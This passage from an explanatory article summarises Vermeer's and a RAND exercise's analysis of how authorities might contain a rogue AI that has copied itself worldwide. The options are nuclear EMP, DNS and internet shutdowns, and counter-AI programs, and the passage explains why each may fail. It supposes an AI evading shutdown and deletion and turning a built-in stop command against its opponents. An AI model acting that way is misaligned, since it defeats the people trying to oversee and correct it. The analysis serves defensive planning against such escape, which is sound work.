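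An electromagnetic pulse creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a pulse strong enough to do this over roughly 100,000 square kilometers. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions.

Even then, many computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centers may have comparable protection. The power grid is more vulnerable, but people depend on it as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using this option could be met.

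Shutting down the internet would not require nuclear weapons. The U.S. government could make the largest network companies stop directing traffic, but it would need to control nearly all of them at once, and many are outside the United States. Another approach would be to shut down the root servers of the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. This looks more practical, since nine of the 12 organizations that operate these servers are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups might keep working for about a day. The system also exists mainly for people's convenience, and a capable AI might not need it.

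Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough and much harder. By one count, there are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks connect, along with hundreds of undersea cables and many private links. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection physically impossible in any useful amount of time. Disabling the busiest of these sites could slow an AI's spread, but it would also disrupt banking, emergency services and much else. Any internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete the copies, and organize that work without the internet.

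The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some might multiply and use up the computing power it needs, while others would search for its copies and delete them. They could use whole data centers, whereas the rogue AI might be limited to machines it could break into. But a program restricted enough to stay under human control might be too weak to win, and a less restricted one could become a second rogue AI. A built-in stop command would help people remove the programs afterward, but the rogue AI might find the command and use it to stop them. Vermeer thinks AI programs are more likely to work than the other two options, though the idea is still highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly for neutralization, because they could not cut off an AI's power or network access right away.

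Vermeer concludes that none of the three is a reliable solution. This supports the pessimists for an AI that has already spread around the world, but he deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data center. He expects local measures to work better than these three where the authorities know which machines to target. He also writes that countries could respond in more ways if they had planned together beforehand. Similarly, the registries that blocked Conficker's addresses could act each day once they had agreed to cooperate.

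A RAND exercise led to a similar judgment. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. Many thought that current capabilities were inadequate, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was responsible. Vermeer helped write the report, so it does not independently confirm his conclusion. In the scenario, the attack had already spread widely, so the exercise could not test whether an earlier response would have worked.

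The players also disagreed about how to respond, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Some of their preferred responses were incompatible, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Emotet's operators and Conficker's author also hid their identities, but defenders could block addresses and take over servers without identifying them. A government deciding whether to retaliate against another country would need to know who was responsible, and an AI could keep spreading while officials tried to find out.
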